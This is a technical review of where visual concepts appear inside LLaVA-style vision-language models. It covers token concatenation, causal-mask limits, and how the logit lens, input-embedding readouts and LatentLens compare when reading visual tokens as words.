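# Where visual concepts sit inside vision-language models that concatenate image and text tokens

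## How a LLaVA-style model turns an image into tokens

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about the image. A typical model combines an image encoder with a large language model pretrained only on text. A small network converts the encoder's output into vectors the same size as the language model's word embeddings, and the language model then processes the image and prompt as one sequence. Most multimodal models follow this design, according to Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), released in 2023, is a simple and much-studied example.

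For a LLaVA-style model to answer a question about a dog in a photograph, information from the pixels has to reach the language model's internal representation of dogs. Researchers have looked for the token positions and layers where this happens. They disagree, partly because their methods measure different things.

### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists the three parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B and their sizes. The image encoder is a 24-layer version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The language model is Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. The projector between them is a two-layer MLP (two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function, GELU, in between).

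Software first makes the picture square and resizes it to 336×336 pixels. The CLIP encoder cuts the square into a 24×24 grid of 576 patches, each 14×14 pixels, and returns one vector per patch. *Imp* (2024), which builds smaller models on the same plan, gives the same count. Every patch attends to every other inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear already carries some information about the rest of the scene.

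The projector then converts each CLIP vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. It processes each patch's vector separately, using the same weights, so the 576 input vectors become 576 output vectors, which are the visual tokens. The projector has about 21 million weights, compared with nearly seven billion in the language model.

| Step | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Colour values | 336 × 336 × 3 |
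| Cutting into patches | A 24×24 grid | 576 × 588 |
| CLIP encoder | One vector per patch | 576 × 1,024 |
| Projector | Visual tokens | 576 × 4,096 |
| Joining with M text tokens | Input sequence | (576 + M) × 4,096 |
| 32 transformer layers | One state per position | (576 + M) × 4,096 |
| Unembedding, at the last position | A score per vocabulary item | 32,000 |

The text takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits the prompt into words and word pieces, and the language model looks up a 4,096-number embedding for each in a table. The full input is then the two lists end to end, which Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write as

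X = [E_A; E_T]

where E_A holds the visual tokens and E_T the text embeddings. (The formula simplifies a little: a short system message usually stands in front of the image.) With a brief question, visual positions, meaning the places in the sequence that visual tokens occupy, outnumber text positions by roughly ten to one.

A visual token has the same width as a word embedding, but the format guarantees no other similarity. Word embeddings come from a fixed table of 32,000 entries, while the projector can output any point in the 4,096-dimensional space. Engineers call input vectors like these soft prompts. They function as prompt text but don't correspond to any words.

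### What happens at each layer

From here on, the language model applies the same operations to all positions, whether image or text. Write h_i^l for the state at position i after layer l, with h_i^0 for the input vector. Each layer computes two things and adds them to the state:

h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l

The term a_i^l is the output of attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. For every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the current state. It compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

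Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M)V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the length of one key. M is the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero. This means a visual position cannot use information from a question that comes after it. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

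The term f_i^l comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. It takes the state after attention, x = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l, widens it with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function φ, and narrows it again with another: f_i^l = W_out φ(W_in x). (Vicuna adds rescaling and a gating step, which change nothing in the argument.)

Because layers add to the state and never replace it, the running vector at a position has its own name, the residual stream. Writing the update out over all 32 layers gives

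h_i^32 = h_i^0 + Σ (a_i^l + f_i^l), summed over l = 1 to 32

so the final state at a visual position is the original visual token plus 64 contributions. Part of the projector's output can survive to a late layer simply because no layer has cancelled it.

After layer 32, the model multiplies the state at the last position in the prompt by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives each vocabulary item a score, and the scores determine the next word. Giving a layer's relative depth as well as its number makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers. Layer 16 of 32, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5.

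### Two rounds of training, and no target at visual positions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the training recipe in the original LLaVA paper, *Visual Instruction Tuning*. In the first stage, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the frozen language model. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen, kept training the projector, and began training the language model. This stage used 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images, which GPT-4 had written from captions and object coordinates without access to the images.

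*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which keeps the two training stages but changes the data and the projector. The first stage uses 558,000 image-text pairs and takes about six hours on eight A100 processors. The second uses 665,000 examples, 40,000 of them text-only conversations, and takes about twenty hours. The original projector was a single matrix. Replacing it with the two-layer MLP raised accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, only from 46.8% to 47.3%, so a linear map could already do most of what the connection does.

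A good deal of the link between image and language seems to exist before the language model's own weights change. The LLaVA-1.5 paper shows a model that had completed only the first stage of training correctly naming the colour of a man's shirt as yellow. That is one chosen example, but in *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine models in this way, updating only the projector. An automated judge gave their captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained model. Freezing the language model is useful to researchers because the model keeps exactly the weights it had as a text model. The second stage of LLaVA-1.5's training changes those weights, so anything found at its visual positions could be partly due to that stage.

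Both stages use the language model's ordinary objective, next-word prediction, and score it only on the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | image, instruction, y_<t), summed over answer tokens t

In text-only training, the target at every position is the next token, but the visual positions in a LLaVA-style model have no such target. Training still affects them indirectly. Answer positions attend to the keys and values of visual positions, so the loss on the answer trains the projector to produce vectors that help predict it. No term in the loss directly trains the hidden state for an image patch of a dog's ear to resemble the word "dog" at any layer, so any such resemblance that researchers find is a by-product.

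Attention in layer 32, the final layer, uses the states that leave layer 31. The state that leaves layer 32 at a visual position goes only to the unembedding, and the model discards the resulting scores. That state therefore receives no training signal and cannot affect the answer.

### From Frozen to the models of 2026

The idea of feeding image vectors to a language model as if they were words predates LLaVA by two years. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced Frozen, a system that trained an image encoder from scratch while keeping the weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model fixed. The encoder learned to turn each image into two vectors that led the language model to write the right caption. Without any training on question answering, Frozen answered 29.5% of questions correctly on the VQAv2 benchmark,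 and 38.2% with four worked examples in the prompt. A control trained on blacked-out images reached 26.2% and 33.3%, so the picture contributed only a few points. Fine-tuning the language model as well lowered accuracy without examples to 24.0%.

Frozen left open how much the new encoder had contributed, since it could learn whatever code the language model would accept. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) prevented this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. Their method, LiMBeR, froze the encoder too and trained only a single linear map between it and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter text model. A linear map can rotate, stretch and discard directions, but it cannot build categories that the encoder's vectors do not already separate. If the captions were accurate, the two networks must have organised some of their content in similar ways.

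The captions were accurate to a degree that depended on the encoder. With CLIP, which had been trained on captions, LiMBeR scored 54.9 on a standard caption metric (CIDEr-D, on the COCO image set). MAGMA, a comparable system with more trainable parts, scored 47.5 in the group's own run. With BEIT, which had been trained on images without any labels or text, LiMBeR scored 22.3, and with a randomly initialised encoder it scored 4.8. On photographs of animals, the caption named the right species 59% of the time with CLIP and 13% with BEIT. When the captions named the wrong species, the animals named with BEIT were about as close to the true species, on a standard taxonomy of word meanings, as those named with CLIP. Training BEIT further on image classification raised the caption score to 51.0.

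Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is imperfect because the encoders supplied different numbers of vectors. This probably matters little here, since an encoder trained on labelled images beat BEIT with two vectors to BEIT's 196. The results suggest that part of what later studies find "in the language model" was already in the image encoder, because CLIP had learned to sort images by the categories that captions name.

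LLaVA put the same connection into a chat model in 2023, and its successors have mostly kept it. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) averages a 64×64 grid of patch vectors down to 256 visual tokens and inserts them in the prompt, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as placing patch vectors in the context like any other token's embedding. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, merges each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one visual token at the input and also adds features from the encoder's middle layers after each of the first three language-model layers, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). This second route is a form of layer-wise injection, which Granite Vision and Cosmos3 also use, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues,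 2026).

The extra route has not become standard. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes testing it and leaving it out because it brought too little benefit for the computation it required. Qwen3.5 also omits it and returns to a single projection at the input, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026). Unlike LLaVA, Qwen3.5 uses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, in three out of four layers, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains. The attention formula above therefore describes only the remaining quarter of its layers.

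Some models go further and remove the encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that most of Google's Gemma 4 models have one, but the 12-billion-parameter version multiplies raw patches of 48×48 pixels by a single matrix and passes the result to the language model. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses a four-layer MLP in place of the matrix. Both models still concatenate image and text at the input. To test what the early layers do without an encoder, Harwath and colleagues placed different captions before the same image and measured how much the states at visual positions changed. In Gemma 4 12B, the states hardly changed up to layer 12 of 48 (relative depth 0.25) and changed quickly after that. The early layers seem to encode the image, as CLIP does in LLaVA, so layer 10 in this model is a poor match for layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5.

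### Presence, shared form and use

Much of the research looks for multimodal concepts, which are internal directions or features that stand for the same content whether it arrived as image or as text. For example, a multimodal direction d for dogs would have a large dot product h·d with the hidden state h at a visual position over a dog and at the word "dog" in a sentence, and a small one elsewhere. One way to look for such directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

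Claims about where visual concepts sit often conflate three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether the concept is present at a position in any form. The second is whether it is there in a form shared with text. The third is whether the model uses it there, so that changing the state at that position and layer would change the answer.

GPT-J might have failed to name the species because BEIT's vectors did not distinguish squirrels from rabbits, or because they did so in a form that the linear map could not translate for GPT-J. Captions alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Merullo and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the encoders' vectors. They found that BEIT's vectors typically held less fine-grained category information than those of the other two trained encoders. So the information was at least partly missing, though linear classifiers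 like theirs would not detect anything encoded nonlinearly.

Visual tokens can also resemble text tokens without carrying any image content. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced every visual token with random noise of the same length in 13 models. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. Yet four standard measures of similarity between the states at visual and text positions did not reliably distinguish noise from real images, and some tended to give the noise higher alignment scores. They trace this mainly to the feed-forward layers, whose output matrices push every state, whatever it encodes, towards a few common directions. Image and text states share these directions, but the directions are not multimodal concepts because they do not pick out any particular content, such as dogs.

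Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) point out in *How Vision Becomes Language* that attention maps show where information travels and classifiers show what can be decoded at a layer, but neither shows what drives the prediction. The last layer of LLaVA-1.5 illustrates this. Suppose the unembedding turns the state of an image token covering the dog, after layer 32, into the word "dog". The content is present in a form shared with text, but no later step uses that state, so the model cannot be using the content there. If the answer mentions a dog, the information must have left that position at an earlier layer.

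## What the concatenated design makes measurable, and what it rules out

The argument about LLaVA's last layer needed no experiment because it followed from which parts of the model use which states. The same kind of reasoning explains why so many studies choose LLaVA-style models, and it rules out some accounts of how these models handle an image.

### Why researchers can follow a patch through the model

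Olson, Hinck and colleagues chose LLaVA-1.5 for its "straightforward architecture where image and text tokens are concatenated" (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025). One benefit of this design is that the state at a visual position keeps the same width throughout the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the state has 4,096 numbers at the input and after each of the 32 layers, so the 576 visual positions of one image yield 576 × 33 = 19,008 vectors that researchers can compare, average or subtract. Because layers only add to the state, h_i^20 − h_i^10 is exactly what layers 11 to 20 contributed at position i.

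Each visual position also keeps its place in the picture. LLaVA lays out the 24×24 grid row by row, so for visual position i, counting from 1,

row = ⌊(i − 1)/24⌋ + 1, column = (i − 1) mod 24 + 1

Image token 300 corresponds to the patch at row 13, column 12, near the centre of the image, at every layer. Olson and colleagues used this correspondence to map features from the projector output and layer 6 back onto 14×14-pixel patches, in an analysis they call preliminary. Frozen doesn't allow this mapping because it compresses the whole image into two vectors.

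Because attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, researchers can also cut a chosen connection completely. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, build their method on this fact. To stop text position t from receiving anything from visual position v in some layer, they change one entry of the mask:

M_{t,v} = −∞

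The softmax then gives v a weight of exactly zero. If a researcher cuts every link from visual to text positions in all 32 layers, the answer cannot depend on the picture. If the cuts begin at layer 16, any remaining effect of the picture on the answer must come from information that moved to text positions in layers 1 to 15.

A cut removes exactly the chosen attention connections, but its effects need careful interpretation. The remaining weights still sum to one, so position t attends more to the other positions, and some of the damage to the answer may come from that. Blocking the last position's access to the image also leaves an indirect route open, since image information can still reach it through the question tokens.

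Finally, tools built for text models accept visual states as they are. The unembedding multiplies any vector of 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder computes its features z from a state x and then rebuilds the state from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Either computation can be applied to an x that doesn't come from a word. An autoencoder trained on a language model's text states fits best when that model stays frozen during vision training. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter projector for GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and froze the language model's weights. An autoencoder trained on GLM-5.2's text states would still match those weights. One trained on Vicuna matches LLaVA-1.5 less exactly, because the second stage of LLaVA's training changed Vicuna's weights.

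Matching widths guarantee only that the computation runs. The unembedding always produces a highest-scoring word, even for noise. Lee and colleagues also point out that the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers, interprets every layer in the output layer's coordinates. A low score for "dog" at layer 5 could mean that the state holds no information about the dog, or that the information is there in another form. Autoencoders offer a partial check, because if the reconstruction x̂ is far from x, the features have missed much of what the state contains.

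### Why visual states cannot depend on a later question

In a prompt with 576 visual tokens followed by a 20-token question, positions 1 to 576 are visual and positions 577 to 596 are text, not counting the system message, which is the same for every question. In LLaVA, no visual state at any layer can depend on the question.

In all 32 layers, the hidden state h_i^l depends only on visual tokens 1 to i. This is true at the input because h_i^0 is the projector's output for patch i. If it is true after layer l − 1, it is also true after layer l, because the mask lets visual position i attend only to positions 1 to i, which are all visual, and the feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

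If a user asks "What colour is the dog?" and then, in a fresh conversation, "Is there a bicycle?" about the same photograph, all 19,008 visual vectors are identical apart from rounding. Counting the connections that the mask allows shows where the question can make a difference:

| Position that attends | Position it attends to | Links per head in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Visual, same or earlier | 166,176 |
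| Text | Visual | 11,520 |
| Text | Text, same or earlier | 210 |
| Visual | Text | 0 |

Only the 11,520 links from text to image, about 6.5% of the total, connect the image to the question. The model therefore can't use the question's mention of a dog to strengthen the dog's patches. It has to pick out what is relevant at text positions, including the last one.

It could happen there in two ways. The query at the word "dog" might match the keys at the dog's patches better than the other keys, so that attention collects mostly dog content. Or a text position might gather a broad mixture from the whole image, and later layers might discard what is irrelevant to the question. The first way requires the dog's patches to have keys that a query from the word "dog" can match. The patches would then share a form with text, but only in the 128 dimensions that one attention head uses for queries and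 keys. The patches' full states need not resemble the word.

The proof excludes adaptation to the current question only. Training can still shape visual states to suit the questions that people usually ask.

The order of the prompt also matters, because visual positions can attend to text that comes before the image. Harwath and colleagues used this in their test with different captions. In a long conversation, the states for a second image can depend on everything said before it.

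The mask also limits which patches can attend to each other. Inside the language model, position 1, the top-left corner, receives nothing from the rest of the picture, while position 576 can attend to all of it. Position 300 can't attend to the patch directly below it, which is position 324. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) objects that the encoder has already given the tokens context from all directions, and that a one-way mask conflicts with this. Lee and colleagues varied the mask and the positions of image tokens for a frozen Qwen3-14B. In all four combinations, the training loss reached a plateau and then fell sharply. This suggests that the mask doesn't cause the plateau, but it doesn't show how much the mask affects accuracy.

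### How late a visual state can still affect the answer

The prediction comes only from the last position's final state, so a visual state can contribute only if a later layer attends to it. Each route to the answer therefore has a last layer at which it can still affect the prediction. The table lists the routes that remain near the end of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Visual state leaving | Relative depth | Routes to the answer |
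|---|---|---|
| Layer 30 | 0.94 | To the last position, directly or through another position |
| Layer 31 | 0.97 | To the last position directly, in layer 32 |
| Layer 32 | 1.00 | None |

A question position can also attend to the image in layer 32, but it can't pass what it collects there to any other position. This is still true when the answer is longer than one word. When the model generates a second word, the new position attends to stored keys and values from the image, and the model computes the ones for layer 32 from the output of layer 31.

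The same limit applies to measures that summarise many positions. Wu and colleagues average the visual states at every layer, including the last, and estimate how much information the average contains about the answer. At the last layer, they attribute roughly 6% of the predictive information to vision alone. An outside observer could decode that information from the visual states, but LLaVA can't use it at that layer. It also can't use the last-layer states at question positions, except at the last position in the prompt.

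This limit applies to the output of a single layer. Other positions can still attend to the visual states at layer 25 in the seven remaining layers, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### Why a position is not simply a patch

The map from positions to patches shows where a vector came from, but the image encoder has already mixed in information from other patches. Finding the word "dog" at position 300 therefore doesn't prove that the corresponding patch shows a dog. Deleting the tokens over the dog may leave evidence of it in other tokens, and cutting connections inside the language model can't undo the mixing in CLIP.

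An experiment in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* suggests that position and content can be only loosely connected. It deleted 80% of the visual tokens in Gemma 3 4B after layer 5 of 34 (relative depth 0.15), then checked how many of the patches relevant to each question survived. On questions about charts, an attention-based selection rule kept 27.0% of the relevant patches and reached 70.6% accuracy, while a learned method kept 23.3% but reached 80.5%. The paper suggests that the surviving tokens may already have carried content from the deleted ones. But the two methods also kept different patches outside the regions marked as relevant, so the comparison can't establish that this mixing caused the difference in accuracy.

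Gemma 4 12B avoids the problem at the input because it has no encoder. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* documentation, the model normalises and projects each patch separately and adds learned vectors for the patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates. All mixing between patches therefore happens inside the language model, where researchers can block it.

Visual tokens also typically have much higher norms (vector lengths) than text tokens, according to Neo and colleagues. This affects any measure of how much a state changes. Vicuna rescales each state before computing attention and feed-forward outputs, so a longer state doesn't automatically receive larger updates. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 10 by only about 6. Visual states could therefore appear to barely change in the early layers even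 if those layers added as much to them as to text states. A text-trained autoencoder's feature values also grow with the norm of the input unless it rescales the input first.

A few visual tokens have unusually high norms. Earlier work on image encoders had found such "register tokens" in background patches and suggested that they hold information about the whole image, so a token over an empty patch of sky could hold information about the entire scene. In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues found about three tokens per image with norms more than two standard deviations from the mean.

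In newer models, visual tokens are harder to match to exact parts of an image. Going by the sizes in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), each Gemma 3 visual token covers 56×56 pixels of an 896×896 image after pooling. A token at the edge of a dog on grass therefore combines dog and grass in one vector, and reading a word from that vector can't show which of those pixels it came from.

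Some models split an image before encoding it. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), fixed square inputs can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To reduce this problem, Gemma 3 uses Pan & Scan, which cuts some images into non-overlapping crops of equal size and encodes each separately. If the border between two crops runs through a dog, the encoder never processes the whole dog at once, and the language model has to combine the halves. Researchers can switch Pan & Scan off because the model uses it only after training.

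In Gemma 4, even the number of rows and columns varies. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a formula for the models with an encoder, which preserve the shape of the image within a chosen limit of N_max tokens. The software multiplies height H and width W by

f = √(N_max × 48² / (H × W))

and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. With a limit of 280 tokens, a photograph 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high becomes a grid of 14 rows and 19 columns, or 266 tokens. A square photograph becomes 16×16, or 256 tokens. Visual position 200 is row 11, column 10 in the first grid and row 13, column 8 in the second. A study that averages over images by position number would mix unrelated parts of the picture.

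### Models that change the attention pattern

Several models relax the causal mask, which affects the two derivations differently. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, describes attention between image tokens in Gemma 3 as bidirectional. Text attention stays causal, so image tokens still can't attend to a question that follows the image. The proof therefore still holds for the image as a block, but the state at an early patch can now depend on later patches. Gemma 4 12B's software has a setting that produces the same attention pattern.

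PaliGemma, an earlier Google model, goes further by removing the mask over the whole input, image and question together. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) did this to get as much as possible out of a small model, and they say in *PaliGemma* that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and update their representations accordingly. The model could therefore strengthen the dog's patches because the question mentions a dog. T5Gemma 2, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* compares with Gemma 3, avoids both limits. It processes image and question in an encoder without a causal mask, and a separate decoder writes the answer. Every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final states, so the last encoder layer at visual positions has a direct route to the output.

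| Model | Can image tokens attend to later patches? | Can they attend to a question after the image? | Can the final visual states affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | No | No |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | No | No |
| PaliGemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| T5Gemma 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the decoder |

Other changes affect which connections researchers can cut. Five out of six layers in Gemma 4 12B use local attention, which by default reaches back 1,024 positions. With 1,120 visual tokens and a 20-token question, the last position can't attend to the first 116 visual tokens in those layers, so blocking those connections there would change nothing. The linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 keep a running summary of earlier positions instead of a table of individual links, so researchers can't cut one link by setting its entry to minus infinity. With layer-wise injection, as in Qwen3-VL,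 the difference between two layers can include injected visual features as well as what those layers computed.

Visual states can include information from the question in T5Gemma 2 but not in Gemma 3, so comparing the two models also gives a rough test of how much this difference matters. In both models, a small trained component called a gate scored the visual states after layer 5 and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. When the share deleted rose from 40% to 80%, scores on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, fell from 78.4 to 57.5 in T5Gemma 2 and from 80.6 to 58.8 in Gemma 3. On GQA, both models lost little more than a point.

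Access to the question therefore brought no clear advantage, but the two models differ in size and design, and five layers may be too few for the question to influence the visual states much. The researchers also trained a separate gate for each type of task, so a gate trained on charts can learn to keep the titles, tick labels and bar ends that chart questions often concern, without any information about the specific question.

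## Reading visual tokens as words at each layer

Three common methods examine what a visual state contains by finding words that match it, and none of them requires training. Each method compares the state h at a visual position with a set of reference vectors, each belonging to a word, and returns the words with the highest scores. The methods get their reference vectors from different sources, and the choice of source largely determines how early in the model visual states seem to match words.

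### Where the reference vectors come from

The first method uses the language model's input table of word embeddings. The score of word v is the cosine of the angle between the state and the word's embedding e_v:

score(v) = h·e_v / (‖h‖ ‖e_v‖)

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, call this readout EmbedLens. The projector's output enters the model at the same place as word embeddings, so the readout is a natural test of whether the projector turns patches into words. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the large norms of visual tokens don't affect the ranking.

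The logit lens instead scores each word v with its row u_v of the unembedding, and a softmax can then turn the scores into probabilities:

score(v) = u_v·h, p(v) = exp(score(v)) / Σ_w exp(score(w))

At the last position, p is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies these formulas to visual tokens and treats p as a description of what the patch shows. However, the model uses the unembedding to predict the next word. In ordinary text, it uses the state at the word "clock" to predict the word that follows, so a state can represent clocks without giving "clock" a high score.

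LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues introduced, compares visual states with the states of words in sentences. The researchers first ran almost three million short descriptions from the Visual Genome image collection through each language model and stored the states at eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each vocabulary item. The score for token t of description c, after layer m, is

score(c, t, m) = h·r_{c,t}^m / (‖h‖ ‖r_{c,t}^m‖)

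where r_{c,t}^m is the stored state. The best match supplies a word, the description around it and a layer number, which can differ from the layer of the visual state. For one patch of a church tower, a good match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

### A worked example with two numbers

The methods can give different results even when a state has only two numbers, though real states have thousands. Suppose a visual token over a clock has the state h = (1.8, 0.8), and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "so" and (0, 1) for "clock". The logit lens returns "so", which scores 1.8 (a probability of 73%), while "clock" scores 0.8 (27%).

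Now suppose the LatentLens store contains a middle-layer state for "clock" at (0.9, 0.4) and one for "so" at (0.3, 0.9). The visual state points in the same direction as the "clock" state and is twice as long, so their cosine is 1. Its cosine with the "so" state is only 0.67, so LatentLens returns "clock".

Applying the logit lens to the stored "clock" state, which came from text, gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the result is again "so". The error occurs because, at this layer, the imaginary model represents clocks from both pictures and sentences in a direction that doesn't match the output row for "clock".

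If later layers add (−0.6, 0.7), the visual state becomes (1.2, 1.5) and the logit lens output changes to "clock". A researcher who used only this lens would conclude that the concept appeared late, although the visual state had already matched the text state for "clock" earlier. The cosine between the old and new visual states is 0.89, so the direction has changed only a little.

Krojer and colleagues found a similar disagreement in an image containing text. For one patch, LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "so" and "potato", which are plausible continuations.

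### Object names appear late through the logit lens

The best-known result placing visual concepts in late layers comes from Neo and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 COCO photographs. Each contained an object covering 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. At every layer, they checked whether the highest-scoring word for each patch of the object matched the object's class. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the patches matched. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, a relative depth of about 0.8. The count of 33 seems to include the input.

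A repeat of the procedure with Qwen2-VL-2B on 253 images gave the right class for only 6.5% of tokens at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.1 of 29 (relative depth about 0.9). Unlike in LLaVA, a few tokens already gave the right class in early layers.

Picking the best layer separately for each image raises the 23.7% above what any fixed layer could average. The measure is still strict, because only the class name counts. On a patterned sweater, patches decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross", which suggest "sweater", "diamond" and a cross pattern. On a child's face, one decoded to "gaz", probably the start of "gaze". Other patches decoded to Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month". None of these would match a class name such as "person".

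Neo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked, because the model isn't trained to predict words at visual positions. In text models, the feed-forward layers gradually raise the scores of candidate words, and the group suggests that the same process acts on visual states even though the model never outputs the results.

That process can also produce misleading words. In a photograph of apples, numbers that might have been a count appeared at background patches. The researchers replaced those visual tokens with an average token, but the numbers remained and the model's description didn't change. The numbers must have come from other patches through attention or from the language model's own tendencies. So a word at a visual position doesn't always describe the patch there, even when it fits the picture.

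### Input embeddings find some names earlier

The logit lens can't show whether the projector supplied a word or the language model added it later. Fan and colleagues therefore compared it with the input-embedding readout on COCO images, using LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, InternVL-3-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model. In the early and middle layers, the input-embedding readout recovered more of the objects' names than the logit lens.

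The test was lenient, since a name counted as found if it was among the five nearest words at any visual position. With 576 positions, each name had 2,880 chances to match. A stricter measure was the share of tokens inside an object's box that retrieved its name. This share was about 2% at the input, rose quickly, and settled at around 10% after layer 7, a relative depth of about 0.2 in a 32-layer model. The plateau begins roughly 19 layers before the average best layer in Neo and colleagues' LLaVA experiment.

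Most tokens still failed to match, but some of them have little image content to find. Fan and colleagues grouped LLaVA's visual tokens and found that about 40% were nearly the same for every image. Some of these are "sink" tokens, which attract attention but carry little content. Their nearest words were fragments such as "igh" and "jav". A larger group, which they call dead tokens, made up about 30% of the total and mostly matched punctuation or partial syllables. Deleting the dead tokens raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

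A readout that fails on a dead token may therefore be giving the right result. For the remaining tokens, a readout can miss information, because one vector can hold more than a single word expresses. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit inside one patch and asked models what each object was, what colour it was and how many there were. For five of the six objects they recognised, the models also gave the correct colour and number. The highest-scoring word at such a position could name only one of these properties.

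### With words in context, most tokens are readable at every layer

Krojer and colleagues compared all three readouts on 15 models. Nine were their own frozen-model setups, pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders. The other six were finished models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each model, layer and method, they sampled 100 patches. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the image, a box around the patch and its neighbours, and the method's five best words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

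| Readout | Interpretable tokens in the nine frozen-model setups | Average over all 15 models and all layers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 | 32% |
| Logit lens | Under 25% in early layers; with OLMo, 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of 32 | 24% |
| LatentLens | Mostly 60–85% at every layer | 68% |

With the logit lens, the share of interpretable visual tokens again rose late in six of the nine setups. With LatentLens, it barely rose, because most tokens were already interpretable at the input. The two methods differed most in the early layers, where the logit lens compares hidden states with reference vectors from the model's output layer.

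Tuned Lens is an existing method that could correct the logit lens for this distance. It learns a correction for each layer so that the decoded probabilities match those of the final layer. In the four setups that Krojer and colleagues tested, it raised the interpretable share by 1.8 points in one and lowered it in the other three. With OLMo and CLIP, the share fell from 34.3% to 25.2%, while LatentLens reached 72.3%. Tuned Lens probably does poorly because it learns to match the model's final output at visual positions, and the output there receives no training signal.

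### How much the interpretability scores mean

The three percentages depend on GPT-5's judgement. To check it, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority label in 84.4% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ is 0.68, which implies a p_e of about 51%. The judge and the humans disagreed in roughly one in six cases. Such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 68% and 24%, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret.

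The broad definition of "interpretable" matters more. Two of the group's control experiments indicate how high a score can be without much specific content. After only 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, LatentLens scored 11.7%. A projector trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture scored 38%, mostly because of generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

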